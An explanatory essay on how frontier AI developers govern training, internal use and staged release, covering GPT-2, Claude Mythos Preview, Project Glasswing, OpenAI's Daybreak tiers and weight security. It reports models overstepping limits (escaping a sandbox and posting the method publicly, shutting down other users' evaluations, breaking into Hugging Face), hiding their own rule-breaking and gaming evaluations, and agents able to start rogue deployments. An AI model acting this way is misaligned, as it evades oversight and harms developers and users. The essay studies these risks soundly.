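# Internal governance and staged release at AI developers, and whether they survive competition

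## What AI developers decide before and after releasing a model

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon also train large models, as do DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. The group is small because entry is expensive. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Within some legal limits, each company decides for itself when a model is safe enough to train further, use internally or release. Its internal governance is the set of rules, reviews and offices it uses to make those decisions.

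Training an AI model produces a very large file of numbers called weights, which are the strengths of the connections between the units of a neural network. Training adjusts these weights until the network gives good outputs. Anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model on their own computers without the developer's knowledge, so what the developer can take back later depends largely on who has a copy.

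### From training to withdrawal

Training has two parts. In pre-training, the developer runs tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months while the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images and sound. In post-training, staff refine the model with selected examples, human ratings and automatic rewards for correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and programming. They also train it to refuse harmful requests. The company makes all of these decisions itself. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, a designated staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, approves development decisions on the basis of the company's risk assessments.

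METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), an essay from a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, argues that training a model is much less reversible than using it internally or offering it to the public through the company's servers. The company can end either kind of use, and the risk from that use ends too. It can also stop a training run at any moment, but it still has the weights, which remain worth stealing even if nobody runs them again. Deleting every copy would solve this, but the company would have to write off its investment.

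Developers alternate between training a model and testing it. Some tests are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Others are red-teaming exercises, in which people act as attackers and try to make the model misbehave. Most large developers have tied such tests to a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Many frameworks set capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. Safeguards here are any measures that reduce the chance of harm from a model, such as monitoring, refusal training and security.

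Twelve companies had published a safety framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of them used capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. OpenAI promises adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches its "High" threshold in biology, which means the model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, where it could for instance enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI promises safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

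Company staff run most of these tests, and executives judge the results. At Anthropic, internal experts draft a risk report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final decision. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally learn of the decision afterwards. Their explicit approval is needed only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose much of the risk anyway.

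The next stage is internal deployment, in which the company itself uses the model, for example to write code or do research, whether or not it also releases the model publicly. This often begins well before the public hears of the model. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expected the most advanced systems to appear first inside the companies that build them, and some never to be released. They reasoned that a model that can do the work of AI researchers helps its owner build the next model sooner, so the leading company pulls further ahead and may prefer not to share the tool. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covers one such model, "Model 2", which the company had not released. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, suggested plausible reasons: the model might be specialised for internal tasks, too dangerous to release, or likely to speed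 up others.

A company can quickly switch off an internal model, but undoing the work it has already done is harder. Anthropic says in its own policy that a model in wide use inside an AI company could have the opportunity to manipulate how its successors are trained, and even the evidence that staff use to judge their safety. METR's claim that the risks of internal use end when the use ends therefore holds only if the model has left nothing harmful behind in code, data or later models.

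In a staged release, the developer first gives a model to a few users or releases it in a limited form, then widens access as evidence comes in. Early users typically reach the model through an app or a programming interface that passes requests to the company's computers, so the weights stay with the company. The company can close accounts, tighten filters or end the trial, but it cannot recall answers that users have already received. Those answers can be used for distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. Bengio and colleagues warn that this can spread advanced abilities even when the stronger model's weights remain private.

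At general release the developer usually publishes a system card, a document about the model's tests, risks and safeguards. It also decides whether to publish the model's weights, which is the one step in the sequence that nobody can reverse. Publishing them lets anyone download the model, study it and adapt it, for instance to a minority language or to records too sensitive to send to another firm's servers. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta have all published weights, and OpenAI did so in August 2025 for the first time since 2019. The benefits to researchers and smaller companies are large. But users can also strip out the safeguards with further training, and the developer cannot make them install a fix, whereas a company that keeps the weights private can repair a fault for every user at once. Hosting sites can take a published model down, which stops casual users, but determined ones will find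 a saved copy.

Developers keep changing a model after it enters general use. They study how people use it, retrain it in small steps, connect it to newer information and adjust the software around it. Test results from before the release therefore apply to the version tested, which may not be the version on sale six months later. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, though this will hurt customers who have built products on it. The company must still guard the stored weights after withdrawing the model.

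### Misuse, theft and the model's own actions

Three kinds of risk run through this sequence, and they start at different times.

Outsiders can misuse a model only once they have access to it. A criminal might ask for help with a cyberattack, or a novice for help with a pathogen. In 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Testing before release suits this risk well. METR compares it to crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, where the danger arises once people use the product. Employees can also misuse a model, and they may have access to it before anyone else, as well as to tools with fewer restrictions than the public product.

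Developers risk having a model's weights stolen as soon as the weights are valuable. A thief would have a model as powerful as the original, could remove its safeguards, and would have no reputation or customers to lose. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case as of December 2025, but this is mildly reassuring at best, because a careful thief leaves little evidence and a victim has reasons to keep quiet. They also cite research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, and note that some developers had made no public security commitments.

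A model that can run programs, send messages and change files can also take harmful actions itself. In early 2025 METR could only describe how an AI agent (a model that pursues a task over many steps with little supervision) might sabotage research, copy its own weights out of the company or win over human supporters, possibly during training. A year later, METR tested for this risk. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR assessed whether agents inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that small rogue deployments were plausible. The agents lacked the means to make one hard to shut down, but METR expected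 that to change substantially within months.

Later reporting supports this. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an article on the news site Axios. The sources said that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have proved difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Anonymous sources are weaker evidence than METR's direct access, and some of these employees have a stake in the internal argument. But inside sources aren't needed to establish the article's point that unreleased models were behind some of the industry's most serious safety incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

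Withholding a model protects the public from outside misuse but leaves the other two risks in place. An Anthropic spokesperson conceded to Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." METR wants companies to keep testing before release but also to test earlier, at the latest before wide internal use, and to secure the weights of one model before they build a stronger one.

### What outsiders can and cannot check

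A developer knows what data went into a model, which safety problems came up during development and how the model scored on internal tests, while almost everyone else knows only what the developer chose to publish. This is the main reason so much depends on the company's own judgement. An independent laboratory could in principle check the developer's claims by repeating the work, but few can spend the hundreds of millions of dollars required. Even less information is public about internal deployment. Stix and colleagues found no public evidence on whether companies scrutinise their internal models as closely as the ones they sell.

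Some of the secrecy is justified, because full disclosure would give trade secrets to rivals and useful details to thieves. METR accepts that hiding a model's existence gives the model a little protection. But outsiders cannot tell whether a redaction protects the public or the company.

Outside evaluators narrow the gap. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's, get the closest view. But companies still set many of the terms. In the 2026 exercise, each participant could leave silently before approving the use of its non-public information, and could redact what it had shared. METR also acknowledged that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment, and that its need for good relations with the companies influenced those decisions. The law also puts some pressure on developers, since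 California, New York and the European Union have built rules on the voluntary frameworks, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026) recounts.

Developers can also miss dangerous abilities in their own models, even though they have the best view of them. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a developer that reports its test results honestly may still be wrong about what its model can do.

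### The pull of competition

A developer that delays a model for another month of testing may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't, while much of the harm from a bad release falls on people who are not its customers. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a market failure, and they found only limited evidence on whether companies' voluntary safety measures work over the long term.

A developer can promise unilaterally to hold back, whatever its rivals do. Anthropic made such a promise in 2023, when it said it would pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. It replaced that policy in February 2026. Anthropic now argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The argument has force because the risk to the public depends on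 all developers together. But every developer can make the same argument about its rivals, and none will pause if they all accept it.

Another answer is pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability progress, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. By the autumn of 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written in favour of pacing, and OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed industry-wide limits on AI development. Both companies also told Mills that they might slow down on their own. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could delay its releases. Anthropic, which had already delayed part of one model's training to improve security, said that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

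Those statements are promises from companies that compete for the same customers and researchers. Their value depends on whether the measures behind them contain misuse, theft and harmful actions by the models, and on whether a company keeps those measures after a rival decides to go without them.

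## Releasing a model in stages

Developers release a model in stages for three reasons. Starting with a small group of users limits the harm the model can do while the developer still knows little about how it behaves. Those users also run into failures that the tests missed, and the developer can fix them before more people depend on the model. And people outside the company gain time to prepare, for instance by fixing software that the model could help attack. How much a small group reveals depends on who is in it and how heavily they use the model. The extra time is worth less the sooner someone else releases an equally capable model.

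### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. The company had trained four versions and at first published only the smallest. Writing for OpenAI in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained that larger versions generally wrote better text, and that the company feared people would use them to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or fill social media with automated abuse.

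The smallest version had 124 million parameters, the individual numbers that make up a model's weights. OpenAI followed it with versions of 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. It published the weights each time, so it could not take a version back. Releasing the smaller versions first was the safeguard, because OpenAI could learn of trouble with one before it published a larger one.

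OpenAI used the nine months for research. Four universities and institutes studied the model under contracts that barred them from passing it on. At Cornell, researchers picked the most readable fake news stories from each version and showed them to readers. About 66% of readers found the stories from the 355-million version credible. Around 75% found those from the two larger versions credible, close to the figure for real *New York Times* articles. A centre at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and found that its output quickly came to reflect the ideology. OpenAI built a detector that recognised text from the largest version with about 95% accuracy.

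Staff also watched public forums for signs of misuse. They found people discussing it but saw nobody doing it, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the early interest to press coverage of the announcement, so the publicity around withholding the model may have attracted some of the people that withholding it was meant to stop. They also said they could not rule out misuse by governments or sophisticated criminals, who are harder to observe.

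Others caught up before the nine months were over. A student at the Technical University of Munich planned to publish his own replication, but changed his mind in June after talking to researchers. In August, six months after OpenAI's announcement and three months before the full release, students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to prove that it was feasible. OpenAI had not known how quickly others would follow, and was largely unable to find out how far they had got. It concluded that secrecy was no longer workable once it had described the model and released the smaller versions.

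GPT-2 is weak evidence that staging prevents harm, since little harm seems to have followed from any version, including the Brown University replication. The research done during the delay is a better argument for it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the aim as gaining time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. OpenAI did achieve some of this, although a tool for detecting generated text is only useful until someone builds a better generator.

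### From closed model to open weights

A developer has more options than publishing a model's weights or withholding them. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access, using systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher |
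| Staged | Access that widens over time | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A website or app that runs on the developer's servers | Midjourney |
| Programming interface | A connection from the user's own software, sometimes with the option of further training | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM |

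Moving down the table makes it easier for outsiders to audit and study a system, but harder for the developer to control the risks. Moving up leaves more power with the few companies that can afford to build such systems. A developer can also restrict any level except the last to selected users. This works fairly well when the model runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can revoke an account, but badly for downloads, because users can pass them on.

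Staged release differs from the other levels in this list because it describes a path between them. Stability AI, for example, planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers before releasing the weights. Someone leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted release, which ended the staging.

The meaning of staged release has also changed since 2019, when OpenAI publicly released successively larger versions of GPT-2. Developers of frontier models now more often keep the weights private and give the same model, or nearly the same one, to successively larger groups.

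### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the fullest modern example of staged release. Training had suggested that the model would be unusually capable, so for the first time Anthropic held a model back for 24 hours from the internal tools in which AI agents work on company systems. During that time, staff ran about a dozen quick checks for dangerous behaviour and found no sign of coherent harmful goals. On 24 February 2026 the company opened the model to wide internal use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, points out that the public did not hear of Mythos Preview until 7 April, six weeks later.

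Those six weeks revealed more than the 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, staff saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. In one test, a simulated user asked the model to break out of a sandbox, a sealed-off computer, and message the researcher in charge. The model did both, then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. When a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation, it shut down similar evaluations belonging to all users. Anthropic changed the training several times in response and considers the final version much improved.

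Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview for a different reason, the model's skill at attacking software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It turned known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working attacks 181 times, while Anthropic's previous best model did so twice in several hundred attempts. Employees with no security training asked it to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete attack by morning. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues named this ability to build attacks as a primary motive for the careful rollout in a later post, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026).

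When Anthropic announced the model, software makers had not yet patched more than 99% of the flaws it had found. Carlini and colleagues expected AI to favour defenders in the long run but thought attackers might gain first if developers released such models carelessly. They wanted defenders to start on the most important systems before similar models became common. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Claude Mythos* that OpenAI had acted with GPT-2 out of general caution about something it did not yet understand, while Anthropic knew what attackers would do with its model.

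Anthropic called the restricted programme Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. Automated monitors watched for misuse but did not block anything, because defenders need to do many of the same things as attackers.

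No rule required Anthropic to withhold the model. The company notes that the decision did not come from its safety framework, under which it still rated catastrophic risks as low. The industry's most prominent case of restraint was therefore discretionary, and the same executives could have decided otherwise without breaking a published commitment.

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. The first partners had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic also said there that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. But on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and described the model's safeguards as robust enough.

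Part of the explanation may be that the company accepted safeguards that also catch harmless requests. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor that Glasswing partners received that day, but separate AI systems called classifiers screen requests to Fable 5 and pass suspect ones to an older, weaker model. At launch they diverted most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, though Anthropic said fewer than 5% of sessions were affected. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single trick that would defeat all the safeguards, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one in a brief first attempt. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic's product manager said the company was being deliberately conservative and expected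 to divert fewer harmless requests over time.

Anthropic soon had to suspend both models temporarily under a US government directive, but it has since kept the same division. In September, it made Fable 5.1 generally available and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The current pair is Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes verification programmes through which security teams and life scientists can apply for the less restricted model. The public got a Mythos-class model nine weeks after the announcement but has never had the version that the first partners used, so limited access has become a permanent tier rather than a stage before general release.

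### What a small trial can find

Some simple arithmetic shows why 24 hours of testing missed what six weeks of use revealed. Suppose that a model fails in some serious way in a fraction *p* of sessions, and that sessions are independent of one another. The chance that one session goes well is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *N* sessions all go well is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

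1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

| Sessions in the trial | Failure occurs once in 10,000 sessions | Failure occurs once in a million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 100,000 | more than 99.9% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | 63% |

A small release stage can miss rare failures. For example, a trial of 1,000 sessions will probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000. If the developer then releases the model to the public and people hold ten million sessions a day, the developer can expect about 1,000 such failures daily. As a rule of thumb, a developer needs about 3/*p* sessions for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs with probability *p* per session, or 30,000 sessions in this example. By the same rule, after 1,000 sessions without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about one in 330.

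The expected number of failures during a trial is *pN*, which also determines the chance of discovering the problem, so a trial can't reveal the problem unless a failure occurs. The benefit of staging is that the first failure will probably happen among users the developer has chosen and is watching, who can report it and perhaps contain it.

Real trials are less likely to reveal a failure than the formula suggests. Staff have to notice the failure when it occurs, and if they notice only one occurrence in ten, a trial of 10,000 sessions has a 10% chance of revealing the problem instead of 63%. Early users may also use the model differently from later ones. If a failure arises only in long, unsupervised programming sessions and the trial has none, *p* is zero for that trial, and more sessions of the same kind will not reveal the failure.

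Anthropic ran into most of these problems with Mythos Preview. In its review of the 24-hour check, it blamed the check's shortcomings on the rarity of the worst behaviours, the difficulty of simulating very long sessions, and a short deadline that focused attention on blatant failures. It also said that keeping the test group small made it harder to cover the variety of tasks staff would later give the model. Monitoring later found that early versions clearly covered up their own rule-breaking in fewer than one in a million sessions with Anthropic's programming tool. A trial of 10,000 sessions would have had at most a 1% chance of finding a failure that rare.

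The choice of early users therefore matters as well as their number. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access. This would widen the range of uses, and auditors could publish unflattering results without fear of losing access. Project Glasswing had no such board. Its members were good at finding software flaws, but they could reveal little about how the model would respond to, say, a distressed teenager.

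Deliberate misuse does not follow the formula, because an attacker searches for the one request in a million that defeats the safeguards and then repeats it at will. Offering outsiders prizes for finding jailbreaks tests for this better than running more ordinary sessions.

### When the delay buys little

A common objection to staged release is that most new models barely improve on what is already available. If this month's model is 2% better than last month's, which the public already has, limiting its release annoys customers without protecting anyone. This is right for many routine updates, especially if the company tests the model well before release and monitors its use afterwards.

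But some models are a large step beyond earlier ones, and Mythos Preview appears to have been one. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index and found the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also called the model a step up over previous frontier systems.

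Sceptics have some evidence too. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited piece of software, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it outperformed earlier tools. *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) cites an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did as well with more help from its user. Serious flaws reported by 21 major organisations rose to 262% above their 2025 average in May, but Epoch AI cautions that Glasswing's credits also paid for far more searching. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already good at finding flaws, while Mythos Preview was much better at turning them into attacks. This supports Anthropic's decision, because an attacker needs a working attack, whereas a defender can often repair a flaw without one.

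A year of small releases can add up to a large change, but a developer that compares each model only with the one before may never see a reason for caution. A sensible developer would instead compare each new model with the last one it tested thoroughly, and make the stages longer when the gap is large.

A rival can also end the delay by releasing an equal model, as seemed to happen to Anthropic within about three weeks. On 30 April the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) noted that the AI Security Institute had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos, and that GPT-5.5 was already available to anyone. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, it was the second model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a company network, although that network had no active defences. The institute also observed that such skills increasingly emerge from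 general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, every company that improves its programming assistant is also moving towards a model that is better at cyber attacks, and a careful developer cannot expect to be the only one with such a model for long.

The comparisons understated the difference between the two models. Epoch AI found that some of them had used an early version of Mythos Preview, and that several tests were too easy to separate the two models. The version that partners received in April completed the institute's harder simulation in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. According to Axios, OpenAI also reserved unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models for vetted security researchers and for government and corporate partners.

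Even if a rival released a truly equal model, some of the benefit of staged release would remain. Software that defenders have already repaired stays repaired. The developer also still has to learn how its own model fails, and it can learn little about that from a competitor's product. A rival's release mainly ends the extra time for defenders. After that, further delay does little to keep the capability from attackers, and it leaves the many defenders outside the chosen group without the model. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need tools of this kind, but in early June about 200 had Mythos Preview.

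The value of a head start therefore depends on how many repairs people finish before a less careful developer reaches the same level, and progress on repairs has been less impressive than the figure of 10,000 flaws suggests. Anthropic reported in June that checking, disclosing and patching the flaws had become the bottleneck. It expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* also describes open-weight models from China closing the gap.

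## Limiting who can use or copy a model

Anthropic could choose the first users of Mythos Preview because it kept the weights and let partners use the model only by sending it requests. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave this kind of arrangement its name. It points out that a trained model is both information, stored in a file that people can copy, and a tool that people can use. A developer can therefore let people use the model without giving them the file.

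Shevlane argued against an older approach, in which developers decided which pieces of information to publish. Microsoft researchers had taken this approach with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive, by publishing the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was useless without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had the full model and could use it for good or harmful purposes. Shevlane put GPT-2's release in the same category because its smaller versions were worse at everything, not just at writing fake news.

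Structured access needs two sets of controls. The use controls govern who may use a model and for what. The modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or rebuilding the model to escape the use controls.

### Servers and identity checks

Most of the other controls depend on keeping the model on the developer's servers. The developer can then screen every request, change the rules and withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous. But honest users have to send their data to another firm and rely on a model that the firm can change or discontinue. They also need an internet connection, which rules out some uses, such as driverless cars. And a user can still train an imitation on the model's answers. The developer can cap the number of requests per account, but a determined imitator will open more accounts.

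Identity checks make that harder, because they tie each account to a person or company that the developer can turn away. Honest users lose their anonymity and some time, and those without the right documents may lose access. The checks fail when someone takes over a genuine account, because the account's real owner would pass them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some attempted misuse of its models involved credentials stolen from business customers.

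### OpenAI's programme for security researchers

A developer has the most reason to ask who a user is when attackers and defenders need the same help. A request to break into a server could come from a criminal or from a consultant the owner hired to test it. Developers have often refused both. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes high refusal rates for defenders across frontier models.

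OpenAI's answer is Daybreak, a programme that loosens the restrictions for vetted users. OpenAI sets three levels of access:

| Level | Who can get it | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary users | General-purpose models with normal safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general-purpose models, for defensive work such as analysing malware |
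| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Models trained for cybersecurity, and fewer refusals on the strongest general-purpose models, for work such as building test attacks |

Individual applicants must be adults with a paid plan, prove their identity and sign in with a physical security key. Organisations describe their security work on a form, and an outside firm verifies the business before OpenAI decides whether it is suitable. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* also requires Red organisations to enforce single sign-on. The GPT-6 Cyber model needs separate approval and by default accepts API requests only from approved IP addresses. The looser settings stay off until an administrator enables them for particular staff or projects. Members may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and may not share or resell their access.

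Joining Daybreak does not change what OpenAI records. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API requests for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or safety requires it. The logs may contain prompts, responses and the results from automated classifiers. Customers can apply separately for "zero data retention", under which OpenAI does not store the content.

The two Daybreak tiers, Blue and Red, differ greatly in what they unlock. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% with normal safeguards and 2.0% under Blue. Blue removes the filters around the model, but the model still refuses because of its training. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available under Red, completed 95.0%.

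Blue is barely an improvement for this kind of work, and individuals cannot apply for Red. Anthropic has a similar programme and also limits individuals to one tier, Defense Access. A freelance researcher who hunts for serious flaws may therefore get less help than a large company's security team. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) raised a related worry that special access for academics could entrench inequalities between research institutions.

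Even with vetting, an approved account can be misused. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse. An approved employee can turn dishonest, or a criminal can steal the employee's login. Either could then use a model that completes nearly every advanced request, so OpenAI needs to watch a Red account more closely than an ordinary one.

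### Fine-tuning, monitoring and suspension

Fine-tuning is further training on a user's own examples. It can teach a model a company's terminology, but also to stop refusing harmful requests. A developer that keeps the weights can forbid fine-tuning or, as Shevlane proposed, vet each change before making it. Vetting slows down honest customers, and a reviewer may miss a harmful purpose behind harmless-looking examples. Keeping the weights also prevents outside researchers from examining the model's internal workings directly. Shevlane suggested that they could send the developer an analysis tool, and the developer would run it and return the results.

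These limits are much weaker when the model runs on the user's own computer. Engineers have tried designing a model so that any change to its weights ruins its performance, or training it to work well only with a secret key. Shevlane nevertheless called control over local copies "an uphill struggle".

Monitoring is meant to catch misuse by people who have already gained access. Checking one request at a time misses an attacker who splits a task into innocent-looking pieces, and connecting those pieces requires storing the earlier requests. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's head of product policy gave the example of a user who asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software and in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect.

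With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began keeping prompts and responses for at least 30 days, including those of business customers who were used to having nothing stored. Many of these customers, such as banks and hospitals, work under strict rules about who may see their records. Anthropic expected the policy to be unpopular and wrote in August 2026 that it posed "real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", but called it essential for detecting sophisticated attacks.

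OpenAI did not follow, and about a week later it previewed Private Safety Processing, an automated system that looks for patterns across conversations and sends OpenAI only a narrow warning signal. The content stays on the customer's systems, or OpenAI stores it encrypted with keys the customer controls. In September, Anthropic announced a comparable system, designed with more than 100 customers. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use the Fable models with no data retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* extends that temporary option to Fable 5.2, released in November.

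Anthropic suspended a safeguard it had called essential for some customers, though it still screened their individual requests. It attributes the change to the difficulties of regulated industries. The timing is also consistent with pressure from OpenAI, but does not prove that such pressure contributed.

Anthropic's new system sends warnings to the customer's staff and does not require any Anthropic employee to review them. This should work well against stolen credentials, because the customer wants to catch the thief. It offers less protection when the customer is misusing the model. For such cases, OpenAI has kept the option to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer, after written notice, to investigate a severe risk.

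A developer that detects misuse can suspend the account, which immediately ends its access to the model. However, the user keeps the answers they already have and can try again with a new identity or another company. OpenAI reserves the right to suspend Daybreak members at its sole discretion and without a refund. A mistaken suspension could leave a security team without its tools in the middle of an attack.

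### Protecting the weights

Identity checks, filters, logs and suspensions apply only to people who use a model through the company's servers. A thief who has copied the weights bypasses all of them, and SecurityWeek points out that the company may never notice the theft.

The standard work on preventing the theft of model weights is a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct methods of attack and five security levels. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and dishonest insiders. Level 5, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, "could plausibly thwart top-priority operations by the world's most cyber-capable institutions", whose expertise may be years ahead of anything public.

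Developers do not appear to publish the level they have reached on this scale. *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes the lack of a public statement and gives the speaker's personal estimate instead. Level 5 is probably still out of reach, since the first revision of a detailed standard for it appeared only in 2026. Outsiders therefore have to take a company's word that its weights are secure, and all its other access limits depend on that being true.

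The same speaker said that researchers' laptops still sometimes hold model weights, and expected companies to confine the weights to data centres. This gives a thief fewer places to look but makes experiments less convenient for staff.

Even perfect protection of the weights would not stop rivals from learning how to build a similar model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the methods and know-how behind AI systems, which are spread across code, documents and people's heads. An employee can reveal some of them in a brief conversation.

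### The dispute over open weights

Developers who publish their weights choose to give up these controls, and they have good reasons. Users can run the model privately, adapt it and build on a version that no supplier can change or discontinue. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, acknowledges that some safety research needs the weights, including part of the institute's own. Open models are also often cheaper. On cybersecurity tasks that both models solved every time, the institute put the cost per task at $12.50 for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro.

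Open models can also help defenders directly. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic also quoted there, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't adapt that fast.

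The objection about power is harder to answer. Under structured access, a few companies decide who may use an important technology, and they have a commercial interest in the decision. Shevlane replied that publishing a model lets everyone use it but gives nobody a say in how others use it. He also doubted that the weak would gain most from open access, since employees cannot use a surveillance system to monitor their employer. He proposed that governments or independent bodies set the rules for access.

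This shows that open weights are a poor substitute for democratic control, but it does not justify leaving the decision to the companies. Critics of concentrated power fear terms like those that let OpenAI suspend a member at its sole discretion. Shevlane's defence works only if somebody outside the company can overrule the company's decisions.

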